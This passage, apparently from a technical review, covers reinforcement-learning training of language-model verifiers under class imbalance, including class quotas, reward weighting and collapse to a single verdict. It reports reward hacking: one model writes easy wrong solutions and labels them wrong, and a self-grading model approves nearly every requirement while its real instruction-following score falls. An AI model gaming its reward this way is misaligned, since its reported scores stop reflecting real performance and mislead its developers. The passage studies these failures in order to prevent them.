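Accuracy was slightly higher without the quotas, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have kept the worse model. One measure of explanation quality also improved, from 0.057 to 0.080. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact that negative predictions are easier to support with evidence from the text.

The quotas made almost no difference on their other two datasets. Removing them changed macro-F1 from 0.851 to 0.857 on legal contracts and from 0.825 to 0.823 on decisions about conference papers. The rarest of the three contract classes made up only 11% of examples, a smaller share than readmissions, so imbalance alone did not cause the collapse. The collapse probably happened because readmission is much harder to predict, so a model that always gives the same verdict gets almost as much reward as one that reasons about each case.

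Ma and colleagues put their correction into the reward. After supervised training, they tried three versions of reinforcement learning on the Tencent sentences. Rewarding only correct verdicts made the grader worse than supervised training on both main measures. Adding a reward for judging whether each sentence matched its source documents helped on only one measure. The grader beat supervised training on both measures only when they also gave extra reward for finding incorrect sentences and an extra penalty for missing them.

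The improvement was very small, with F1 on incorrect sentences rising from 0.338 to 0.345. Based on the published scores, that is about 333 of the test set's 1,123 incorrect sentences found instead of 323, with about 15 more false alarms. The standard error of the grader's recall is about 0.013, or 15 sentences, so the gain could be due to chance. The grader also identified the worst answer to a question 36.9% of the time, up from 36.4%, or about one more question out of 214. The trend during training is stronger evidence that the extra reward helped, because F1 rose in the version with it and kept falling in the two versions without it.

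In this task, one output contains verdicts on many sentences, some correct and some incorrect. If all the verdicts are normalised together, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cancel their relative weights. Normalising each sentence separately would cancel them.

### When the model supplies its own labels

Class balance is harder to maintain when the correct solutions are unknown. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model generate 32 solutions to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. They then trained the same model to verify solutions, using equal numbers of verdicts on the most common answer and on the least common one.

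They compared this with an earlier training method that didn't balance the two kinds of verdict. Under that method, the verifier came to accept almost no correct solutions and reject nearly all incorrect ones. Because each rejection made the model revise its answer, final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, since the earlier method also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO.

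With balanced training, the smallest model's verifier caught nearly 50% of wrong answers, up from about 22%, and still discarded about 5% of right ones. Its J therefore rose from about 0.17 to 0.45.

Pan and colleagues also argue that GRPO automatically concentrates on the verifier's weaker class, because each group's push on training is largest when its verdicts are evenly split. For example, if the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the push, given by √(c(1 − c)), is 0.22 for the right answers and 0.49 for the wrong ones. This works only while the verdicts on the weaker class are mixed. If the verifier accepts 99% of wrong answers, their push falls to 0.10, less than half that of the right answers. The effect therefore helps a mediocre verifier improve but can't be relied on to correct one that has collapsed.

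A model that both writes and judges solutions can also create a majority class. When Yang, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the verdicts and used the model's latest solutions as training data, it learned to write wrong solutions, which is easy, and label them all wrong. Training on fixed solutions prepared in advance prevented this. Inverse-frequency rewards would remove the advantage of always giving the same verdict, but the model could still raise its informedness by writing wrong solutions with obvious mistakes.

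The opposite collapse can occur when a model grades its own answers and the grade is its reward. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions by having it check each of its answers against a list of requirements. The reward was the share of requirements the model marked as met. Without safeguards, the model learned to answer "yes" to almost every check. Its reward rose, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that simple rules can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps.

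Class weighting can't fix this, because the reward contains no true labels to weight by. Measuring J on a few hundred independently labelled answers would at least reveal the problem. Dash and colleagues applied their correction outside the reward for answers. They also trained the verifier on labelled and replayed examples, and added a penalty for approving more answers of every kind.

Checking more requirements doesn't help if the verifier is uninformative. For a list of requirements, the expected reward is the false positive rate plus informedness (J) times the share of requirements met, with both measured on single requirements. Averaging more judgments reduces the noise in the reward but doesn't change how much the expected reward rises as more requirements are met.

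### Choosing where to apply the correction

| Work | Overused verdict | Where the correction went | Evidence for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | Incorrect | Advantage, after normalisation | Collapse under ordinary GRPO |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues | Incorrect | Batch, equal classes | Collapse on unbalanced data, none on balanced |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Incorrect | Reward, or balanced data | J of 0.50 without, 0.55 and 0.57 with |
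| Zhou and colleagues | No readmission | Batch, quota for each class | Macro-F1 of 0.586 without, 0.652 with |
| Ma and colleagues | Correct | Reward | Small gain, possibly chance |
| Pan and colleagues | Incorrect | Batch, equal classes | Baseline also used another algorithm |
| Dash and colleagues | Yes | Extra verifier training and a penalty | Collapse without safeguards |

These experiments give better evidence of collapse than the supervised trials, because in several of them, verifiers gave nearly the same verdict every time. None used κ or had a majority class of 99%.

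Balancing the batch is a sensible first choice because it works with any way of computing advantages. But at 1% prevalence, an even split risks memorisation just as oversampling does. A compromise is to fill 20% of each batch with harmful messages and multiply their advantages by up to four. Calculating the weights from the class shares in the batch avoids correcting for the imbalance twice.

A verifier trained this way will apply roughly the threshold that maximizes J, and will therefore raise many false alarms on live traffic. The developer can make it stricter by sampling several verdicts on each message and flagging the message only if most of them are "harmful". This offers limited control because reinforcement learning tends to make the verdicts on a message unanimous. If the verdicts are unanimous for nearly all messages, it is better to raise the reward for clearing harmless messages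 and train a little longer, while checking recall on each class separately.
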